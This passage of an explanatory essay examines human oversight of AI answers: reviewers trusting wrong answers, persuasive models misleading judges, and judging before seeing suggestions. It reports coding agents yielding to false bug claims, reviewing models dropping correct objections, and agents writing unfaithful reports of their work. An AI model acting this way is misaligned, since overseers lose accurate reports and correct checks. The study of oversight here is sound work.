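In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could research the claims online. Half of them also received GPT-4's advice on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong answers. A separate source did protect Kwon's agents, but theirs was a staff directory that settled the question. People searching online choose what to look for and may look for support for the answer they have just read.

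Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the answer right. This doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm, because people may have had longer conversations about harder questions. But the gains could have come from people simply answering when they knew and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

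This habit works well as long as people know things the model doesn't. As models improve, that will be true less often for general knowledge. It may remain true for longer with a company's records, because an engineer can know about last week's server change before anyone has written it down.

Reviewers may also find wrong answers harder to reject as models become more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for one answer and a judge decided whether to accept it. The model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and stronger models led judges to make more wrong decisions.

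### When a model checks a person

A model that reviews a person's work can also give in too easily. Coding agents often changed working code when they were wrongly told, by a user or in a bug report, that it was broken, though models differed widely in whether they challenged a false claim.

For a reviewing model, dropping objections when people insist is harmless only if they insist more when they are right. Suppose 10 of the 100 statements in an engineer's document are wrong. The model objects to six of the wrong ones, about the rate at which GPT-6 Astra found unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, and to five of the 90 correct ones. If the engineer defends everything and the model then drops half its objections at random, only about three errors remain flagged. The engineer has fewer objections to deal with, but each remaining one is no more likely to be right than before.

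If the model instead opens the relevant record before dropping an objection, it can drop the five mistaken ones and keep the other six, but only if the record is current. This way, the model treats the engineer's insistence as a reason to look again rather than as evidence.

The 60% rate comes from text that agents wrote, and the model could compare that text with the logs. A model that reviews a wiki page without access to the live system would probably catch fewer errors, since an outdated server address looks just like a current one.

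### Judging before or after seeing the answer

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The reviewer could instead judge first and then see the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues mention this delay as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, along with presenting arguments for the alternatives.

A second opinion is useful when people and AI judge differently, and judging separately preserves those differences. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, based on over 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than either medical professionals or AI alone, because people and models made systematically different errors. A person who has already seen the model's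 diagnosis may repeat its error instead of offsetting it.

The ratings Shi and colleagues collected give an idea of how much the order could matter. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 of every 100 questions. People were right on 13 of those without its suggestions and on seven with them. On the 65 that Sonnet got right, people made about 16 mistakes without the suggestions and 11 with them. The gains on these 65 questions mask the losses on the other 35, much as the cockpit aid's successes outweighed its failures in the students' totals.

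For someone whose job is to catch the model's errors, the number of errors caught matters more than the overall score. Suppose a team looks up the right answer whenever the person and the model disagree. If people judge before seeing the model's suggestions, the team looks up about 28 answers per 100 questions and finds 13 of the model's errors. If they see the suggestions first, it looks up about 18 and finds seven. At half an hour each, the ten extra look-ups take five hours and reveal about six more errors, so judging first is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than losing about an hour of work.

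These numbers are only a rough guide, since the raters who saw the suggestions may not have been chosen at random. The calculation also assumes that the team has a reliable source for checking answers. If the team settles disagreements by asking the model to explain itself, people may accept the same wrong answers they would have accepted at the start.
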